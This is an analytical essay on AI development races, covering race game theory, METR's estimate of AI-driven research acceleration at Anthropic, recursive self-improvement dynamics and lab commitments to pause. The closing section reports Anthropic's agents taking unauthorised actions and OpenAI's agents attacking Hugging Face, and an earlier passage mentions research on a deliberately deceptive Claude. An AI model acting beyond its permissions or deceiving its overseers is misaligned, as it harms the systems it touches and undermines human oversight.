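*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one rival can be ahead. Two countries choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to pacing development than to refusing it. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who opposes full RSI, co-wrote the paper, which had not been peer reviewed.

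The paper's formulas give similar ranges to the extension of Conitzer's game. In a winner-take-all race between equals with little technological uncertainty, both countries race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the countries are less sure whether anyone can build superintelligence, both thresholds fall, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in one of the paper's cases.

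When one country is far ahead, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. It would pause alone once losing control of the AI was about as bad as winning was good. The follower would keep racing until losing control was almost four times as bad.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this result to Amodei's September plan. It argues that China would stop racing only if it became more afraid of a catastrophe, and that the plan's limits on chips would not persuade it to stop. The formulas support this, since a country that falls further behind has to fear a catastrophe more before it prefers to pause. But Amodei could reply that, by the same formulas, a country that falls further behind is also less likely to win by racing.

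### Cutting corners and keeping secrets

Developers can also decide how carefully to build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

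The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so more reason to take risks. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. In the example with five fully informed teams, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

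The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where the others stand. When they do know, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team, and if the two are close, the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. A team that didn't know how close its rival was would have less reason to take that risk.

These percentages aren't forecasts. When e is 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory, so the teams take risks that people who fear extinction more than defeat would refuse. Newer work does support the result about the number of teams. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Some firms keep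 racing even when they expect a bad result, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

To end a stag hunt, rivals need to know that the others have not started RSI. But inspectors who check this may also find out how close each developer is to being able to start, and too much information can be dangerous. Secrecy has its own drawback, since Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build. Katzke and Futerman discuss a similar problem in arms control, where a country has to prove that it is complying without exposing its military secrets. A good inspection would therefore show whether a developer had started RSI while revealing as little as possible about its capabilities.

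### When the race has many rounds

The players in Conitzer's game choose once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. Repetition often helps people cooperate, because someone who cheats can expect retaliation later. The threat of retaliation is weaker if RSI could give the cheater a permanent lead or cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody to retaliate. In Root's model, repeated play makes the competition between the United States and China worse.

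The danger can also be harder to see when the game is repeated. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. An unsafe company earns 2.4 if its rival is safe and 2.0 if its rival is unsafe, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 in the same two cases. Unsafe development therefore earns a company more in every round, whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies even earn more than two safe ones. The harm comes only at the end, when the winner of a prize of 100 faces a risk that has built up over the rounds. RSI would be worse in one respect, since the losers and everyone outside the race would face the risk too.

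Developers still have a chance to build trust in the early rounds, when mistakes do less harm. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave them all better off. Anthropic's six-week delay could be a small step of this kind. But rivals can infer little from a past delay about what the company will do next time, when it may have more to lose by stopping.

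## How much AI is speeding up AI research, and how large a lead that could give

The payoffs in these games depend on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If the effect is weak, a developer that reaches recursive self-improvement (RSI) three months early will stay about three months ahead, and people will have time to notice and fix problems. If it is strong, the first developer may gain a lead that its rivals can't close, while its systems change faster than anyone can check them. A strong effect therefore raises both the prize and the danger, which strengthens the arguments for racing as well as those for refusing to race.

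### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work.

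METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, an acceleration factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

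METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, a year would bring less than four extra months of progress, while at 3 times it would bring two extra years.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the acceleration factor is 2, AI's help alone would have produced a factor of about 1.8. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and contributes much less on its own, so METR was measuring AI-assisted research, not full recursive self-improvement.

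The index's estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But the index may understate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research.

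Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The technical description of Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

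McCandlish's second reason is a good one, since publishing the methods could speed up the whole race. But it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and Anthropic's public account had been less informative than it could have been. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close to two the estimate was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of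 acceleration".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Why Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic

Anthropic's best-known figures are that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code and "leads" 26% of its model research and development. Both measure Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work goes. If Claude wrote all the code but researchers spent most of their time waiting for training runs, the first figure would be 100% even though research would be little faster. The trend in the second figure is still useful to track. Forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates it to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and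 to near-full automation by the end of that year.

Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring speed. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

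Kwa bases his inference on how people respond when code takes much less time to write. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and other work had taken half their time, even instant code could at most have doubled the amount they wrote. An eightfold increase suggests that they found extra uses for code. One reader of Kwa objected that those uses may not be very productive, because teams can now test more product ideas but still find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

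The highest estimates come from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

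Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, so the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes a similar argument and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates that AI speeds up the research work itself about tenfold.

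In this example, even instant thinking and coding would only halve the project to 50 days. A company in that position would be close to its limit, and could speed up much further only if it got more chips or if AI found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments. A twofold speedup could therefore be an early step toward a much larger one, or close to the most that AI assistance can provide.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

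Following one improvement around the loop helps to tell these possibilities apart. A company's research effort consists of people, AI systems and chips for running experiments. That effort produces a better algorithm, which makes the next AI more capable, and the new AI then adds to the effort. But the easiest ideas are usually found first, so the next improvement of the same size takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI's extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

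Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each later one needs 20% more work, and the company keeps the same number of people and chips. The table shows how long each improvement takes, depending on how much each new AI adds to the company's research output.

| Improvement | AI adds nothing | Each AI adds 10% | Each AI adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
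| Second | 14.4 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Third | 17.3 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 20.7 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 24.9 | 17.0 | 4.9 |

If each improvement makes research 10% faster, the fifth takes 17 months instead of 25, but each still takes longer than the one before. At 20%, the speedup exactly cancels the growing difficulty, so every improvement takes the same time. At 50%, each improvement takes only four-fifths as long as the one before.

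Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, a term familiar from epidemics, for the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes the next improvement. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The ratio is about 0.5 in the table's middle column and 2.2 in the last.

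The ratio depends on the whole research process, so it can be above 1 for a mediocre AI and below 1 for a brilliant one. If an AI's ideas have to wait for human reviewers or for chips to run experiments, less of the potential gain is realized. An AI that would add 50% with unlimited chips might add only 15% if most of its ideas have to wait, and self-improvement then dies out.

In the last column, every improvement takes four-fifths as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 60 months (12 + 9.6 + 7.7 and so on adds up to 60). Ord points out that this requires the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. If training and testing a new model takes at least three months, every improvement after the seventh would take three months. Progress would then be exponential, unless the improvements themselves became larger.

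Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. If A log A replaces A^r in his growth equation, A rises as a double exponential. Whether growth becomes infinite matters less for safety than for mathematics, because a regulator would already find it very hard to keep up if improvements came every three months instead of once a year.

More chips and staff can't make up for a longer cycle indefinitely. In Burtsev's model, extra research capacity makes self-amplifying progress more visible, but a small gain can be multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much a company spends. A rule that lengthens the cycle, such as a waiting period, would therefore limit the speed of the process even if it didn't change the reproduction number.

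Research also becomes harder as a field uses up its good ideas, so a period of self-amplification can end on its own. Burtsev acknowledges that a scientific breakthrough could then start another.

An industry can have a reproduction number above 1 even if no company in it does. Suppose that two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools and people who change jobs. Burtsev's method gives them a joint number of 1.1. This complicates a developer's claim that its own research is too weak to start anything dangerous, because the claim could be true of every developer separately even when their joint number is above 1.

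### How close the process is to sustaining itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried in September to quantify the condition under which AI progress can keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The condition is met if the product is above 1.

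They set the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third, they estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold, which is that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what AI engineers report about their own work.

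So the loop was too weak to sustain itself, with a product of 9% × 6.5, or about 0.6. In the same model, this is consistent with METR's November finding. An outside push that speeds up progress by 10% produces a further 6%, then 3.6% and so on, for a total of 25%. As long as the company keeps adding people and chips at its usual rate, a loop with a product of L eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − L). That is 2.5 times for a product of 0.6 and 2 times for 0.5.

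A twofold acceleration therefore doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, since a loop at half the critical strength would be enough to produce it. But such a loop takes several generations to reach its full effect, and Anthropic reached twofold in about a year, so the loop may be stronger than 0.5 and its effect still growing. Cunningham and colleagues say that the 9% has been rising, and that both the data and the model are very uncertain. In Burtsev's model, a process that has only just passed the critical strength looks much like ordinary acceleration. The most telling evidence would be an acceleration factor that kept rising from one generation of Claude to the next while staff and chips grew at a steady rate.

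The acceleration could also be uneven across abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the self-improvement loop to work, so AI might become superhuman at making training cheaper while remaining poor at running a business.

AI might also improve only some parts of AI development. If a piece of software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall at the parts AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take few resources to check, such as reducing the computing a model needs to answer questions. Checking a new model architecture takes far more.

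### Which doubts survive November

Before METR's assessment, sceptics could reasonably explain the signs of acceleration. Most of the visible jump came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used more computing power for it than the trend would predict, in which case progress would slow again with later models. The post also raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, and mentioned the writer Ramez Naam's attempt to correct Mythos Preview's score by rescaling it.

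METR's findings greatly weaken the first explanation, because METR had access to Anthropic's computing records and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The later internal models also make it harder to dismiss Mythos Preview as a single jump. But thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed.

Another objection was that AI helped only a little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's best guess is well above that range, although its low-end estimate of 1.3 would make him roughly right. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the estimate upward.

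The benchmark evidence is still open to doubt because METR relied partly on Anthropic's own index. The result also depends heavily on the choice of data, as the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models shows. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, but they come from people at Anthropic. Better evidence would be a similar acceleration on tasks that Anthropic had not seen and could not easily check automatically.

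A shortage of data is harder to assess. Models learn from human writing, and the supply of good writing grows slowly. For tasks with a clear right answer, a company can let a model practise and train it on its successes, but this doesn't work for deciding which research direction will look wise in two years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on both sides.

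METR saw no sign that data, chips or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This counts against the prediction that progress will soon stall. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and said it was not confident in its assessment. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, outside readers can't tell whether the data problem has a solution or just hasn't become serious yet.

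The need for chips could also return after those 12 months. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever larger amounts of computing, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or slow economic growth may limit the supply. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that fast growth in a finite world usually bends into an S-shaped curve, but they say it is unknown at what point this would happen to automated AI research. RSI would very probably level off eventually, as the sceptics say, but a developer deciding what to do next year needs to know whether that would happen before or after people lost control.

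The sceptics' strongest argument is still that AI research depends on human judgement. McCandlish says that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. People also did better than AI in Anthropic's test of research decisions, in the cases where they had chosen well. If good judgement is what limits progress, AI's help with everything else will matter less and less. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", so this objection could weaken quickly.

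### What a three-month lead turns into

Suppose two developers work at the same pace and one is three months ahead. The leader then doubles its pace while its rival carries on as before. Each month, the leader makes two months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes one, so the lead grows by a month every month. After a year, it is 15 months of work at the old pace.

The calculated lead depends heavily on the acceleration factor. After a year, it would be 6.6 months with METR's low figure of 1.3 and 27 months with its high figure of 3.

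The size of the lead depends even more on what the follower does. In every row of the table, the leader doubles its pace at the start. The last column shows how long the follower would then need to match the capability the leader has after a year, leaving out anything the follower gains by copying.

| The follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Lead after a year |
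|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 15 | 15 months |
| Doubles after a year | 15 | 7.5 months |
| Rises by half at the start | 9 | 6 months |
| Doubles after three months | 6 | 3 months |
| Doubles at the start | 3 | 1.5 months |

In the fourth row, the follower speeds up once its AI is as good as the leader's was at the start. The lead is still three months, but the gap in capability has doubled.

METR examined only Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Google and OpenAI also say that AI is speeding up their research. If they are gaining as much as Anthropic, the speedup has made everybody's progress more dangerous without giving anyone a longer lead.

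These numbers also help to test Amodei's argument about military advantage, in which he imagined a country three years behind. A leader that starts three months ahead would need 33 months to get three years ahead at twice its rival's pace, or 11 months at four times the pace. A decisive lead therefore requires either a much stronger effect than METR found or a rival that stays at half the leader's pace for almost three years. It also requires broad progress, since a lead in tasks that are easy to verify might not give a country much military power.

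A careful developer hopes to use its lead for safety work, but the last row shows how faster research would leave less time for it. If both developers double their pace, a three-month lead shrinks to six and a half weeks. A six-week delay would use up nearly all of that, and Anthropic has already made a delay at least that long.

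## Whether it is worse for the leading developer to do it

Some people think pursuing RSI is worse when the leading developer does it, because the leader creates new capabilities and sets the pace that everyone else tries to match. Followers mostly reproduce capabilities that already exist, so a six-week delay at the company in third place would hardly change when full RSI arrives, whereas the same delay at the leading company might.

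Suppose the leading developer will reach full RSI in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. If the rival quits, full RSI still arrives in 12 months, but if the leader quits, it arrives in 15. The leader is therefore bringing full RSI forward by three months, while the rival isn't affecting when it arrives.

This assumes that the rival would work just as fast alone. If a third of the rival's progress comes from the leader, for example through published methods or copied models, the rival would need 22.5 months without the leader. The leader would then be bringing full RSI forward by 10.5 months. When a leader says its rivals "will do it anyway", that may be partly because its own work helps them.

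However, as in the extended version of Conitzer's game, a second RSI effort can add to the danger even if it doesn't advance the frontier, especially if the follower has weaker safeguards. The claim about leaders is therefore more convincing about when RSI arrives than about how dangerous it is afterwards.

### How a leader speeds up its rivals

Publication is the most open way for a leader's methods to reach its competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading companies now reveal much less about their methods, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence partly because releasing it could help others go faster.

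A rival can also learn from a model without knowing how it was built, by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI also hides the full reasoning of some of its models, which leaves rivals less to copy.

Theft could transfer even more. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a thief could wipe out the leader's advantage in a day. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about hackers backed by foreign states and about people who might get jobs at the company under false identities. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing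 clusters, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said AI was uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry, so other companies' secrets are probably no safer.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. OpenAI in effect trained the founders of Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors. All seven had worked at OpenAI, and in 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* called it "hardly surprising" that Claude was very similar to OpenAI's models.

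A leader can speed up its rivals without giving them technical help, just by showing that something works. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI Roundup 147* reported that Sam Altman declared one at OpenAI three years later, after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI reportedly shelved plans for advertising and shopping agents so that staff could work on ChatGPT. The second case also shows a follower putting pressure on a leader. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes more risks when the second team is close behind.

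A leading developer that kept its strongest models secret would give rivals nothing to read, copy or be alarmed by, although they could still hire its staff or obtain its model weights. But the public would know less about what the developer was building.

### Starting from the leader's latest model

The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that RSI might help followers overtake the leader. If GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a rival with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. He directs this argument at people, including Amodei, who expect RSI to secure America's lead over China.

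If Whitfill is right, the winner's model becomes a research tool for everyone behind it, which makes winning the race worth less than the competitors think and makes the leader's work more dangerous.

His argument depends on the follower getting access to the model. OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for its own researchers and sell something weaker, or limit how much outsiders could use it. Developers already keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and the gap between these and their public models may grow as research speeds up.

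Holding models back is expensive, however. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that needs that income can't hold back its best model for long, so followers will often get to use something close to it. Full RSI could change this by making a model's research worth more than its sales. The leader would then have a good reason to keep the model to itself, and followers would lose its help in catching up when the lead mattered most.

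### Jeremy Howard's rule for the leader

In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, proposed barring the company with the top-ranked model from using it to work on frontier AI, while giving everyone else access to it. Willison (2026) reproduces the thread, in which Howard says that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance". He also thought the rule would prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its best model for frontier research and saying it would sabotage others who tried.

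Howard would rather open up RSI and "democratize it as much as possible" than see a slowdown. He argues that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should first make sure that it can't use that model itself. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, because the company could accept that restriction without waiting for its rivals.

But the rule would not stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the leader has a level-10 model and its rival has a level-9 model. Building a model one level above your own takes three months with help from a level-10 model, or four months with help from a level-9 model. Howard's rule stops the leader from using its level-10 model, but the leader could go back to its previous, level-9 model and still reach level 11 in four months instead of three.

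A stricter rule would make the leader stop all work on stronger models. The rival would then take three months to reach level 10, using the leader's model, and another three to reach level 11, so the frontier would reach level 11 in six months instead of three. After that, the old leader would be behind and could use its rival's model to catch up. The strict rule slows progress most when one company is far ahead and hardly at all when the rival is close behind, and the leading companies are only months apart.

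It would also be hard to decide who the rule applied to. One company may have the best coding model while another is ahead in mathematics, and a company could avoid the top ranking by not releasing its strongest model. Giving everyone access would make misuse easier too. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up", and Howard's rule would make it much easier.

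The best thing about Howard's rule is that it gives a company less reason to rush into first place, because everyone except that company could then use its model for research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period resembles a small part of the rule, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to share the model, and after two weeks the company can use the model to get further ahead.

### Spending a lead on safety

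Being ahead also gives a developer more opportunity to do good. In the example where the leader would reach full RSI in 12 months and the follower in 15, the leader could spend almost three months on safety work and still arrive first. If the follower paused for three months, full RSI would still arrive in 12 months, and the follower would be further behind. A leader's good example also has more influence, as Amodei argues.

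This is a good argument for giving up some of a lead to improve safety, but it justifies building a lead only if the developer later gives some of it up for that purpose. A company that always uses its lead to get further ahead speeds up AI development across the field without making it safer.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Waiting can also be expensive. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted in June, Dean Ball pointed out that companies recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A leader that waits therefore gives up its most profitable months, while a follower that waits has less to lose.

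Anthropic's share prospectus gives less reason to expect such sacrifices. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace development alone. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves RSI. Five weeks later Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so the company has gone slightly further by itself. But if it believes that it needs RSI to survive, it will find it very hard to use its lead to delay RSI.

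### From holding back to leading

Anthropic was once much more wary of being ahead. It had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, the race began, and Anthropic released Claude. Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.

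In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it would be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Anthropic did not promise never to build the strongest model, but many people concerned about AI safety believed it was trying to stay just behind the frontier. A year later, it released Claude 3 and announced that the strongest version outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks.

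The company's reason for staying near the frontier was that it believed safety research required advanced models. Vox described Evan Hubinger training a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard methods could remove the deception. A weak model might not deceive well enough for the experiment to be useful. But this reason only requires a company to be near the frontier, since researchers can run such experiments on a model a few months behind the best one.

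By November 2026 Anthropic had a special rule for any of its models that "advances the frontier", so it clearly expected to build some. The commercial race explains much of the change, since customers pay most for the newest models. Amodei may also have learned from the 2022 delay that holding back gains only a few months. A leader whose rivals are a few months behind should expect to gain roughly that much, and the time may be worth having if people use it well.

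### Two promises that depend on who is ahead

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included Anthropic's earlier promise to halt if its safeguards fell behind. That promise did not depend on the company's position in the race. An Anthropic employee who pushed for the later change says the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

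In February 2026 Anthropic added an appendix on competitors to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The July text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires a delay for a leader when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.
- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

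Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't, it will delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

This turns the idea of using a lead to delay into a rule, and it limits what Anthropic can lose, because the company is allowed to resume before a rival overtakes it. The second condition is weak because rivals keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close, and without that evidence it doesn't have to delay. The rule would be much stronger if Anthropic had to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival *was* close.

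Anthropic also doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as "significant". Amodei considers even six weeks a lot to give up, so a three-month lead ought to qualify.

Under a separate commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. That leaves out a close race against a careless company, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it may still pause in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

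GovAI reports that Anthropic also rewrote the policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could force a costly pause. The new policy instead tempts Anthropic to believe that rivals are catching up.

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

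This promise addresses the fear that a careless rival will win, because a follower has no safety reason to race a careful leader. But OpenAI would first have to judge that its competitor was careful. If the competitor were Anthropic, OpenAI would have to accept that its own former staff were running the safer project. The timing could already be about right if Jack Clark is right that full RSI may come in 2027, though an AI that can build its successor might still not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

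If one careful company were clearly ahead, the two promises would work well together, because the leader could pause for safety work and the follower would help it instead of overtaking it. Both promises are weakest in a close race, when Anthropic can say that its lead isn't significant and OpenAI can say that it expects to get there first.

### The autumn of 2026

The latest evidence is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after its own agents took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI also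 paused some training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so Anthropic wasn't the only company to lose time.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the new training delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, saying that it had postponed training for more than a month to protect its model weights against theft. It warned investors that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

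Google kept releasing stronger models. Freedom Bunker reports that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the company said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". To critics of Amodei, this looked like proof that one company's restraint just lets another take over.

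The dates don't support that conclusion. Google released the first of these models before Anthropic announced any delay, and must have started training them even earlier. Google would probably have released them whatever Anthropic did. Pretraining is also only the first stage of building a model, so the delay could not yet have made Anthropic's products worse. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. If it loses customers because of the delay, the loss will show in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

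Outsiders can't easily check the delay either, because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day that training starts. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments, and that Amodei expects them to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

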